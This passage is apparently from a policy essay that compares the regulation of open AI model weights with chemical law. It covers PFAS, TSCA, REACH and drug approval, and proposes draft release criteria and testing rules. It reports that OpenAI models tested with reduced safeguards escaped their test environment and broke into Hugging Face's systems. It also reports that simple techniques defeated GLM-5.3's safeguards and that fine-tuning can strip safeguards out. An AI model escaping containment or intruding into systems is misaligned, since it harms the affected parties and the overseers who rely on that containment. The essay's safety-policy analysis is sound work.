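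Listing models by name would fail much faster than listing PFOA did. DuPont needed a research programme to develop GenX, whereas anyone can fine-tune a listed model in an afternoon and upload the result under another name. A list would have to include derivative models, just as the treaty's entry for PFOA includes related compounds that break down into it. Even then, it would miss similar models from other developers.

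Language models also have no obvious equivalent of the shared structure that defines PFAS. Those chemicals last largely because of their fluorinated carbon. Nearly all language models have a similar design, but regulators can tell little from that design about whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. They would have to define the class by what its members can do, and define it in advance, because a five-year evaluation would outlast several generations of models.

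### Whether persistence can sort models

The first criterion in a draft rule is release mode, meaning whether outsiders will be able to have their own copies of the weights. This separates open models from hosted ones, but it doesn't distinguish among open models, because nearly all of them persist. A soil half-life of 180 days is a useful threshold for chemicals only because most of them break down faster. How long people keep using a model does vary, but the decision has to be made before release, when nobody knows how long that will be.

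Persistence can, however, determine how strict the other criteria should be. Suppose a model has a dangerous use that its testers missed. The expected damage is roughly

*p* × *h* × *L*

where *p* is the probability of such a use, *h* is the damage it does each month, and *L* is the number of months before the damage stops. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a host could find and fix the problem within a month, while an open model would remain useful to attackers for three years. *L* is then 36 times larger for the open model. A regulator willing to tolerate the same expected damage from both should let *p* × *h* be only a thirty-sixth as large for the open one. The true ratio could be much smaller if defenders adapt quickly, or larger if the host's monitoring also reduces *h*.

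So persistence has two uses in the draft. It brings open weights within the rule, and it justifies a lower threshold for danger.

### Draft criteria for weights

The obvious candidates for the other criteria are safeguard durability, dangerous capability after modification, and added capability over what is already public. The first two are closely related. Let *C*(*B*) be the greatest capability for some grave harm, such as making a biological weapon, that a skilled team can get by spending *B* on modifying the model and combining it with anything else public. *C*(0) is the capability without any spending. If *T* is the level at which the capability becomes unacceptable, safeguard durability is the smallest *B* for which *C*(*B*) reaches *T*. A model with no dangerous knowledge may never reach *T*, even if its safeguards are weak.

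For added capability, let *P*(*B*) be the most that the same team could achieve for the same money without the new model. The draft rule covers a release if all of the following hold:

1. The developer plans to publish the weights, or to give them to so many people that a leak is likely.
2. *C*(*B*) ≥ *T*, so that a team with the chosen budget could make the model dangerous.
3. *C*(*B*) − *P*(*B*) ≥ *D*, so that the release would add at least a chosen amount *D* to what people can already do.

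Safeguard durability is not listed separately because the second condition already covers it. Doubling the cost of removing a safeguard matters only if it pushes dangerous uses beyond the chosen budget.

The regulator would choose *B*, *T* and *D*, and the budget, *B*, is the easiest to get wrong. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers working on a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. They point out that a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and upload the result for everybody else. Each later user then spends almost nothing, so the relevant budget is that of the most capable group likely to publish its work, not that of an ordinary user.

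The estimate of *C*(*B*) also has to include documents and software tools. Tse and colleagues report that removing hazardous material from the training data resists fine-tuning far better than safety training added afterwards, but that the model can still use dangerous information supplied in a document. Testing the model without a search tool would therefore understate the danger, much as testing BCPS only in fish did.

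A second way for a model to be covered could copy the logic of vPvB in REACH, where very high build-up takes the place of evidence of toxicity. For weights, very high general ability could take the place of evidence about a particular danger. The rule would then cover any planned release that was much better than all public models at science, programming or long independent tasks, even if testers had found nothing alarming, again because they may have missed something.

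The serious drawback of this route is that it would catch the best open models, which are often the most useful. A chemical's very high build-up in the body has no benefit that regulators need to protect, whereas most users want high general ability in a model. The second route should therefore lead only to closer examination, and a regulator should need actual evidence of danger before refusing a release.

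### Measures in use or proposed

Existing rules rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold but below the former American one. The 70-billion-weight version comes to about 6 × 10²⁴, below both.

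Compute is a useful criterion because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, far below the European threshold. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can also gain some of its ability with little compute. Toh and Jain conclude that compute should serve as a floor and not a ceiling.

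The draft rule would use compute as a screening test, much as chemical companies begin with cheap laboratory data. High compute would lead to proper testing, but low compute should not be enough to exclude a model, especially one derived from a powerful model or specialised in biology or cyberattacks.

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access in place of a single threshold. Most models would stay fully open. A model that exceeds safety thresholds but has clear scientific value might go only to vetted researchers, who could download it or use it in a protected environment without obtaining the weights. A model that nobody could release safely would stay private. The tiers are useful, but Özcan and colleagues give no numbers for deciding which one applies. They leave the thresholds largely to national AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

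Two releases in May 2025 show why common thresholds matter. Anthropic applied stricter protections to its hosted Opus 4 model because it might help people make weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 with minimal restrictions, although it scored higher than Opus 4 on an aggregate of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how well a model can help people make weapons, so the score doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, and no shared test existed that could have settled the question.

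Toh and Jain go further towards a usable test. They grade a system by its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the field where it is used, and its purpose and safety record, then assign it the highest tier it reaches on any of these. Including autonomy is worth copying, because a model that can work for days without supervision may be more dangerous than one would guess from its answers to written questions.

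Letting any one measure decide also brings more harmless models under the rule. If four independent tests each wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless models, about 19 percent of harmless models will fail at least one. The draft rule instead misses more dangerous models, because it requires a model to meet several conditions at once, as the Stockholm Convention does for chemicals. If the tests for *T* and *D* each correctly identify 90 percent of dangerous models, and their errors are independent, both tests will identify only 81 percent. A drafter has to decide which error is worse. For the gravest harms, missing a dangerous model is probably worse than delaying a harmless one, because released weights cannot be recalled.

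The most detailed proposal for open weights is the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. It combines four factors: where and how people deploy the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed society's ability to withstand the harm. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may release green models fully, must restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and must suspend the release of red ones.

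Including society's resilience improves on the draft above, which treats *T* as fixed. If every company that sells synthetic DNA checked its orders properly, society could tolerate more biological knowledge in an open model. But resilience varies between countries, and a published model reaches all of them. A threshold based on conditions in the developer's country could leave others exposed.

Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should face a lower capability threshold than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. The argument is sound if testers measure the model as released. If testers remove the safeguards before measuring, lowering the threshold because users could remove them counts the loss of safeguards twice. Only the larger number of users and the longer duration of harm would then justify a lower threshold.

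Another part of the framework bases the intensity of evaluation on how a model compares with the best closed models. It reserves the most intensive checks for models that exceed them and allows lighter measures for models well below them. This resembles the bands that Doe and colleagues want for chemicals. However, the comparison point moves whenever a company announces a better closed model. A model that helps somebody attack a power grid may then drop into a lighter band, even though it is as capable as before. The framework also sets no numerical thresholds for its zones and relies on "holistic judgment". This leaves much of the decision to the developer, which has its own reasons to prefer release.

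### Three models under the draft rule

GPT-2, GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 illustrate how the draft would work. OpenAI published the full 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 language model in 2019. GLM-5.3 is a recent open-weight model from Z.AI, and Fable 5 is Anthropic's hosted model.

| Criterion | GPT-2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release mode | Open | Open, after restricted access | Hosted only |
| Safeguard durability | Almost no safeguards to remove | Needs testing | Developer can still repair them |
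| Dangerous capability after modification | Far too low | Needs testing | Outsiders cannot modify the weights directly |
| Added capability over public models | None | Depends on the date of release | Not relevant without release |
| Result | Not covered | Examined before release | Outside this rule |

Safeguard durability cannot be a criterion by itself. GPT-2 has practically no safeguards, so it would fail any durability test, but removing them would give nobody a dangerous ability. The same is true of millions of small models.

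GLM-5.3 is the kind of model the rule is for. Z.AI itself cited dual-use risks, meaning the same abilities could serve good or harmful purposes. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Under the draft rule, only the final publication would count as a release, provided Z.AI kept the files until then. Whether the rule covered the model would depend on its test results and on whether a rival's model with the same abilities was already public.

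Fable 5 may be the most dangerous of the three if misused, but the rule doesn't cover it because its weights are unpublished. Similarly, REACH exempts certain substances from PBT and vPvB assessment if a factory makes them and uses them up on the same site. Both exemptions assume containment, so Fable 5's should end if Anthropic plans to publish the weights. Protecting the weights from theft and limiting what customers can do through the hosted service would require separate rules.

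The draft could wrongly flag a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The model would probably meet all three conditions because attackers could use it to break into systems. But the software's maintainers could use it to repair the flaws first, so releasing it might make everyone safer. The draft's conditions cover only what attackers gain. The model should have a chance to pass at the next stage, when the regulator weighs benefits, but maintainers would lose time waiting.

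The rule could also miss a series of small steps. Suppose testers score capability from 0 to 100, with *T* at 60 and *D* at 5, and the best public models allow a score of 58. A developer publishes a model that raises the score to 62. This exceeds *T* but adds only 4 points, so the rule does not apply. If four more releases each add 4 points, the score reaches 78, a total gain of 20 points, and the rule still never applies. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation and recommend periodic reviews.

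A firmer remedy is to compare each new model with what was public on a fixed earlier date. With the baseline fixed at 58, the second release would add 8 points and be covered by the rule. A later model that only matched the second would also be covered, even though blocking it would achieve almost nothing. The regulator should therefore use the fixed date to decide which models to examine, and current public models to judge how much a refusal would still prevent.

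## Deciding who must produce the evidence before release

The draft criteria depend on measurements, and a regulator cannot know what a skilled team could get a modified model to do until testers have tried. The developer has the model and the expertise, but it may have reasons not to test thoroughly. A law on the burden of proof determines who must run the tests and what happens if nobody does. American and European chemical law settled these questions in nearly opposite ways.

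### When the agency has to find the evidence

Under the original TSCA, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand. It had to describe the chemical, its expected uses and the planned volume, and hand over any test results it already had, but it did not have to run new tests. If the EPA did nothing within the 90 days, the company could start production.

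The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that most notices contained no test data and only about 15 percent included health or safety data. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to run them voluntarily. EPA scientists instead made predictions by comparing each new molecule with similar ones that had already been tested. In a 2001 industry study of polymers, these predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to trout but wrong about toxicity to algae in roughly a quarter of cases.

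The EPA's position was weaker still for the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began in 1979. Before it could order a test, it had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was substantial. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. The agency therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could require companies to produce more. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported complete test data for only six chemicals since Congress passed the act. By 2005 the EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 2013 GAO found that a testing rule could still take three to five years to finalise, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to carry it out.

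In 1998 the EPA found that 43 percent of 2,863 high-volume chemicals had no public data on any of six basic properties. Companies then voluntarily agreed to supply data on most of them, far more than two decades of compulsory testing had produced. But they declined to do so for about 300, and the agency had no quick way to compel them. Voluntary testing of AI models has the same weakness, because the developers who refuse may be the ones whose evidence a regulator most needs.

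GAO reported that the EPA's reviews of new chemicals led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000, or about 11 percent. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after officials signalled that controls were coming, and the EPA imposed controls or testing on more than 1,200 other chemicals. Some of the withdrawn products may have had poor commercial prospects anyway. Even so, the total far exceeds the five restrictions on existing chemicals, although the EPA knew little about either group. A company waiting for permission has a reason to cooperate, and no customers depend on its product yet.

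### A hundred studies were not enough

The burden of proof also depends on how much proof the law requires. The EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

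TSCA required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, weighing the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had not calculated the risks that would remain under intermediate measures, because it believed no exposure was safe. It completed no further restrictions on existing chemicals between 1990 and 2005. In 2024, under the amended act, it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

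The court had a point about milder options, since a regulator that goes straight to refusing a model may lose benefits that a staged release would have preserved. But if the regulator had to estimate the costs of every alternative for every model, and defend those estimates in court, it would not finish its first case before the model became obsolete. A rule on weights should therefore require the regulator to consider milder options, but not to prove that each one would fail.

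### Persistence as a reason to shift the burden

Even the old TSCA let the EPA restrict a new chemical when the agency lacked information about it and the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. In a 1999 policy the EPA explained how it would use this power on new chemicals that were persistent, bioaccumulative and possibly toxic. If a chemical had a half-life of more than two months and a bioconcentration factor of at least 1,000, the EPA would generally impose controls until the company supplied test data. If the half-life was more than six months and the factor was at least 5,000, it would generally ban commercial production until the tests were done.

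This EPA policy is probably the closest American precedent for a rule on weights. The agency could make a company wait because its chemical was persistent and built up, without having to prove that it was harmful, since a mistake would last. However, the policy covered only new chemicals, and officials usually had to estimate both properties from the molecule's structure.

Congress moved the burden further in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical, so a company can no longer proceed just because the agency hasn't objected. Congress also let the agency order tests without a full rulemaking and dropped the requirement that it choose the least burdensome measure. Even with these powers, the EPA has struggled to recruit and retain the staff it needs to meet its deadlines, and in 2023 GAO warned that this would probably continue without better workforce planning.

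Companies say that the new system deters innovation. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's summary of a congressional hearing in January 2026, a witness named Carey said that the EPA received 593 notices for new chemicals in 2015 and 154 in 2025, a fall of 74 percent. The timing fits the complaint, but we can't tell from two years' figures how much of the fall is due to the reviews rather than to higher fees, a changing industry or companies' use of exemptions, or how many of the missing chemicals would have been harmful. Another witness, Woodruff, warned that a draft bill before the committee would make it harder for the EPA to get the data it needs.

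*House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026) reported that the House Republicans' bill would make it harder for the EPA to take extra time over new chemicals. According to a summary by Hill Heat (2026), any finding of unreasonable risk would also have to consider how likely the harm was under the uses the manufacturer identified. A similar clause in a rule on weights would be a serious mistake, because the developer's list of intended uses does not bind anyone who downloads the files.

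A Senate draft followed in February. It would also extend the EPA's power to charge manufacturers fees by 20 years (Bloomberg Law, *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*, 2026). Congress postponed both efforts as the midterm elections approached. It extended the fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After the elections, Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the rest of the act alone. The EPA must therefore still make a finding before manufacture, but its power to charge the fees that partly fund this work expires within days unless Congress renews it.

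The EPA can still let a company produce first and test later. In August 2026, two campaign groups sued over its approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors. The companies may start production but must stop at set time limits unless they or their consortium have submitted certain test results (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says the EPA identified possible risks, including cancer and "even sudden death", and admitted it could not calculate them.

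After those approvals, the EPA can still stop production if the test results are late or alarming. This arrangement would not work for open weights. If a developer published a model and promised test results within a year, a regulator could not undo the release if those results were late or alarming.

### When the company has to bring the evidence

REACH instead requires companies to provide data before they can sell a substance, under its principle of "no data, no market". The duty to register begins when a company makes or imports one tonne of a substance a year. GAO told Congress in 2009 that European law generally made companies provide data on health effects, whereas TSCA left the EPA to obtain them.

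A company must supply more data as its tonnage rises. At one tonne a year, it supplies basic physical data and a few simple toxicity tests. At ten tonnes, it must add further tests and a chemical safety assessment. Longer animal studies generally start at 100 tonnes, and the fullest requirements apply at 1,000 tonnes. Companies need ECHA's agreement before carrying out many of the more demanding animal tests.

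Companies had to register existing chemicals too, in stages that ended in 2018. By then they had registered about 21,500 substances in roughly a decade. Comparing that figure with the EPA's 200 testing orders somewhat overstates REACH's advantage, because a registration may rely on old studies or on comparisons with similar chemicals. But REACH did make companies assemble a file on each substance, which TSCA had never done for chemicals already on the market when it took effect.

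Many of the registrations were poor. ECHA checks that a registration is complete, and the company may go ahead after three weeks if it hears no objection. Registration is not approval, and a closer inspection may come years later or never. German authorities who examined registrations for high-volume chemicals reported in 2018 that about a third failed to meet at least one data requirement. In the same year, ECHA found gaps in roughly three-quarters of the registrations it inspected closely, although it had selected ones it suspected were weak. The European Commission later required ECHA to inspect at least 20 percent of registrations, up from 5 percent.

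A duty to submit evidence only produces paperwork unless someone competent reads it. For chemicals, a late inspection is still useful because ECHA can demand the missing tests while the company continues to sell the substance. But an inspector who finds a gap in the evidence after model weights are published can only improve later release decisions.

REACH also lets scientists use less than a tonne of a substance a year in a laboratory without registering it. Companies developing a product or process can apply for a five-year exemption, which ECHA may extend. ECHA can require them to supply only named customers, keep the substance away from the general public, and collect whatever remains for disposal afterwards. A rule on weights could copy the first two conditions by letting vetted researchers use a model on the developer's servers. If researchers had the files, the rule could not ensure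 that every copy was collected afterwards, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Tonnage is a bad guide to how much evidence to require for model weights. A few kilograms of a chemical usually endanger fewer people than a thousand tonnes, so it makes sense to let companies start with small volumes and test more as production grows. A published model has no such early phase, because the first download is already a complete copy. The closest substitute is to require more evidence for more capable models and, before publication, as more people get access.

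### What DuPont's silence says about disclosure

Requiring a company to run tests is different from requiring it to disclose what it already knows. DuPont had evidence about PFAS from around 1961. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, DuPont's researchers later also found links to birth defects and prostate cancer. At the time, no federal law required the company to report such findings about an industrial chemical.

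TSCA introduced that duty in 1976, but DuPont still withheld evidence about PFOA. In 1981 it learned that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and during the 1980s it found the chemical in drinking water near its West Virginia plant. The EPA brought a case only in 2004, after Rob Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont on behalf of a farmer, sent the agency documents he had obtained through the lawsuit. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million, roughly 0.06 percent of its sales of about $27 billion that year, without admitting that it had broken the law.

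Larger penalties and protection for whistleblowers would make concealment less attractive, but they would not help when a company never ran the tests. A company that must report bad results but need not look for them can comply by not testing, and a strict duty to disclose may even discourage it from testing. TSCA also did not generally require companies to report reassuring results, which EPA officials told GAO would have helped them predict the toxicity of other chemicals.

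Evidence that reaches a regulator may also never reach the public. About 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained something the company claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those, which suggests that many of the others would not have survived a challenge either. AI developers have good reasons to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of how testers made a model dangerous could help others do the same. A regulator should see those details, and the public should at least learn which tests the developer ran and what it concluded overall.

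The most useful safeguard against developers hiding test results, as DuPont did, would be to make them register important tests before running them. A regulator could then ask about any registered test whose results were never reported. Registration would also make it harder for developers to choose a favourable method afterwards, a problem the essay on forever chemicals describes in arguments that a model is fit for release.

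### Could AI have something like drug approval?

Many proposals for regulating AI borrow from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a scheme for frontier AI, describes approval regulation as a system where a firm cannot market a product, and sometimes cannot develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. Approval demands more than REACH registration because the regulator must judge the evidence before the product goes on sale.

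Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, has examined whether its model fits AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that mandatory testing and the regulator's power to refuse approval reinforce each other. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than they are. They also follow the prescribed methods, partly because they will submit other products later and want a good reputation. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

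Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can identify the product and the firm, observe that development and testing are taking place, and measure most of the harms that matter, and the number of firms is manageable. AI meets these conditions only partly. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools may change its risks, so it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product. Companies that deploy models may also know too little about them to test them properly, particularly if they only downloaded the weights.

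Measuring harm is harder still. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and can count cases among thousands of patients, but there is no large sample of AI catastrophes. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined, just as banks' stress tests before 2008 left out a severe enough fall in American house prices. Carpenter (2024), in an earlier solo draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle, alongside the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions. He also warns regulators against the opposite error of imagining the end of the world and automatically choosing the harshest response.

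A rule that applies when a model's weights are published needs less surveillance than a rule on training. A company can train a model in secret, but publishing it for general use is easy to notice, and the best-known developers publish under their own names. A publication rule would still miss anonymous uploads and leaks.

Open weights fit the drug model worse than hosted AI does in another respect. The FDA can change a drug's label or take it off the market, so it can in practice reverse a mistaken approval. It can also ask for further studies after approval, although companies are often slow to provide them. Carpenter cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator could not usefully restrict or withdraw weights once they were published, or ask for further studies of them, so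 the evidence would have to be good enough by then.

Carpenter himself suggests learning from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, before committing to full approval. He points out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and he expects AI policies to be easier to reverse than health policies. This approach is sensible for the great majority of models. But if developers published dangerous weights during a trial of lighter rules, those weights would stay public even after the government changed the rules. Carpenter acknowledges that the most severe risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. Registration would therefore suit most models, with approval required only for the few that meet the draft criteria.

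### Who tests, who pays and how long it takes

The developer should have to produce the evidence, as under REACH, because it has the model and chooses when to publish. But others should also test the model. The regulator could specify the core tests, and an independent team with full access could repeat some of them without telling the developer in advance which ones. The team would also need the underlying records, not just a summary.

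Testing a dangerous model is itself risky. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI tested models on an internal cyberattack benchmark with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. If one of the largest developers could lose control of a test, a small team shouldn't have to run the same test in its own office, which is an argument for secure public test facilities.

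Chemical companies share the cost of tests under REACH, and *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* describes a comparable system in American law, called "data compensation". Whoever paid for a test may have exclusive use of the results for a time, and later companies pay to rely on them, with arbitration if they can't agree on a price. This works because two batches of the same molecule behave alike, but two AI models don't, so developers can share less. They could still share test materials and facilities, and the regulator could measure once, for all developers, what people can already do with public models (*P*(*B*) in the draft criteria).

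How much evidence is enough depends on how good the tests are at finding danger, and much less on the length of the file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of the models that reach this stage are dangerous, and that the tests never flag a safe model. If *s* is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9]

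If a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, passing tests that catch half of dangerous models reduces that chance to about 5.3 percent. Passing tests that catch nine in ten reduces it to about 1.1 percent. A clean result from a weak test is therefore little evidence of safety, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the tests can detect danger, such as results from trying them on models in which somebody has deliberately hidden a dangerous ability.

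Finally, the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under the old TSCA the company could go ahead, but under the amended act it has to wait. For weights, automatic permission could allow an irreversible release just because the regulator was short of staff, while automatic refusal could let a slow or hostile regulator block a release by doing nothing. Delay also matters more for models than for chemicals. Six months is less than 2 percent of the life of a chemical that sells for thirty years, but half the life of a model that will be outdated in a year.

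A reasonable compromise would let the evidence determine what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If an independent team has completed the required tests and found no dangerous capability, the developer could publish the weights. If tests are missing or the results are worrying, the weights would stay private, but the developer could offer the model through its own servers while a separate panel decided within a fixed period, say 30 days. The regulator would refund its fee and explain the delay. A developer with a good case would wait weeks rather than years, and a regulator could not block a release by staying silent.

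### Would testing protect the largest developers?

In July 2026, amid reports that American officials were considering a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) He argued that testing, not assumption, should determine whether open models are more dangerous than closed ones. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and added that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

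Anthropic sells access to closed models, so critics suspect that safety rules would also help it against competitors who give their models away. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues more generally that large firms can hire lawyers and compliance teams and survive a delay, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot. Mishcon de Reya agrees that a rich laboratory could absorb mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team. It considers a capability threshold right in principle, but does not think that AI companies should set the threshold alone.

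The experience of small firms under REACH supports the critics to some extent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dossier for 10 tonnes a year costs €50,000 and one for 1,000 tonnes costs €1 million. If each company recovers the cost from one year's sales, the smaller one must add €5 to the price of a kilogram and the larger one only €1.

The European Commission's 2013 review of REACH found that the costs were a heavier burden for small and medium-sized firms. In response, the Commission cut their registration fees, by up to 95 percent for the smallest. The cuts gave limited relief because the fee is usually a small part of the total cost, and the data cost more. A later study for the Commission found that some companies had dropped low-volume products. ECHA had prepared for as many as 60,000 registrations at the 2018 deadline, which covered the smallest volumes, but received about 33,000.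 It may have overestimated the number, so the shortfall does not measure how many firms gave up. Still, tiers, discounts and shared data evidently did not remove the disadvantage for smaller firms.

A capability threshold should protect small AI developers better than tonnage thresholds protected small chemical firms. REACH applies to chemicals at just one tonne a year, whereas most small developers build models far less capable than those at the frontier. A university that publishes a modest model for a minority language would have nothing to test. A team that fine-tunes a powerful public model would also have nothing to test if its version were no more dangerous than the original, which people can already use. For a company training a model close to the frontier, a $1 million test would add half a percent to the cost of a $200 million training run.

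The cost of testing would be hardest to bear for a small team that makes a real advance on top of somebody else's open model. If the team spends $100,000 on further training and its model meets the criteria, the same test would cost ten times that amount. Exempting small developers would solve this problem but defeat the purpose of the rule, because a small team's model can be just as dangerous as a large developer's. Open developers also have more trouble recovering the cost than chemical firms do, because they cannot charge for each copy. Public money should therefore pay for most of the testing when a small developer plans to give its model away, in return for results that everyone can use.

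Applying the same tests to open and closed models would remove one form of favouritism. The draft rule does not do this, because it covers only the publication of weights and leaves hosted models to other laws. If those laws required less testing, a developer could save money by keeping its model closed. Anthropic's proposal avoids that problem, but the same tests would still burden open developers more. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add monitoring and release the model anyway, whereas the developer of an open model may have to keep it private. Testers also have to examine an open model in more forms, which costs more. These differences result from the way weights spread and would exist even if closed developers had nothing to gain. They do, however, give closed developers an interest in where the thresholds are set, which is a good reason to have somebody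 else set them.

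## Testing a model as others could modify it

Testers must first decide which version of the model to test. Chemical regulators face the same decision because many substances change after release. For example, soil bacteria and animals turn the insecticide heptachlor into heptachlor epoxide, which lasts longer. REACH therefore requires companies to assess a substance together with its relevant breakdown products. For open weights, the equivalent is to test the most dangerous model that a capable outsider could make from the files.

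### How chemists standardised their tests

Much chemical testing follows guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. To test a chemical in soil, a laboratory labels it with radioactive carbon, mixes it into soil samples and keeps them in the dark at a steady temperature, usually for no more than 120 days. Chemists track the carbon to measure how fast the chemical disappears and to identify the products it forms, normally including any that reach 10 percent of the original dose.

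Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratory followed the OECD's testing guidelines and its rules of good laboratory practice. Those rules require a written plan before the study starts, complete records and inspections. American regulators had introduced similar rules in the late 1970s after discovering that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated results. Because countries accept the same data, companies avoid repeating tests in every market. Each country can still draw its own conclusions from the data and decide how much risk to accept.

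In a soil test, the soil does the transforming. A model changes only when people change it, so testers have to play the part of those people. They could do this in five steps:

1. Measure what the model can do as shipped.
2. Give it further training aimed at dangerous tasks, then measure it again.
3. Let outside auditors work with the weights themselves.
4. Find out how much effort the safeguards withstand.
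5. Compare the results with what people can already get elsewhere.

### The model as shipped

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the three weeks after its release in June 2026. One test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 possible capabilities that it achieves, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

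The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. The two institutes ran ExploitBench and also told the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

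GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for the model. The security firm Irregular tested the model in 13 attack scenarios, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the model's safeguards by Anthropic's researchers and quotes CAISI's September assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

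| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% (CAISI), later 24% (UK AISI and CAISI) | 32% (UK AISI and CAISI) | 54.4% (Z.ai) |
| Longer attacks | 11 of 32 steps on average | 17 of 32 steps on average | 3 of 13 scenarios completed at least once (Irregular) |
| Safeguards | Refused most openly malicious questions but no exploit-building tasks | Did not prevent attempts to build exploits | Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time (Anthropic) |

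The ExploitBench scores are not fully comparable, because the testers used different settings. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), explains that a task's result combines everything the model achieved across three "revisions". This can raise a score considerably. A model with a 40 percent chance of achieving a capability on each of three independent tries would achieve it at least once 78 percent of the time. Even the two official scores for GLM-5.2 differ, and the later assessment doesn't explain why.

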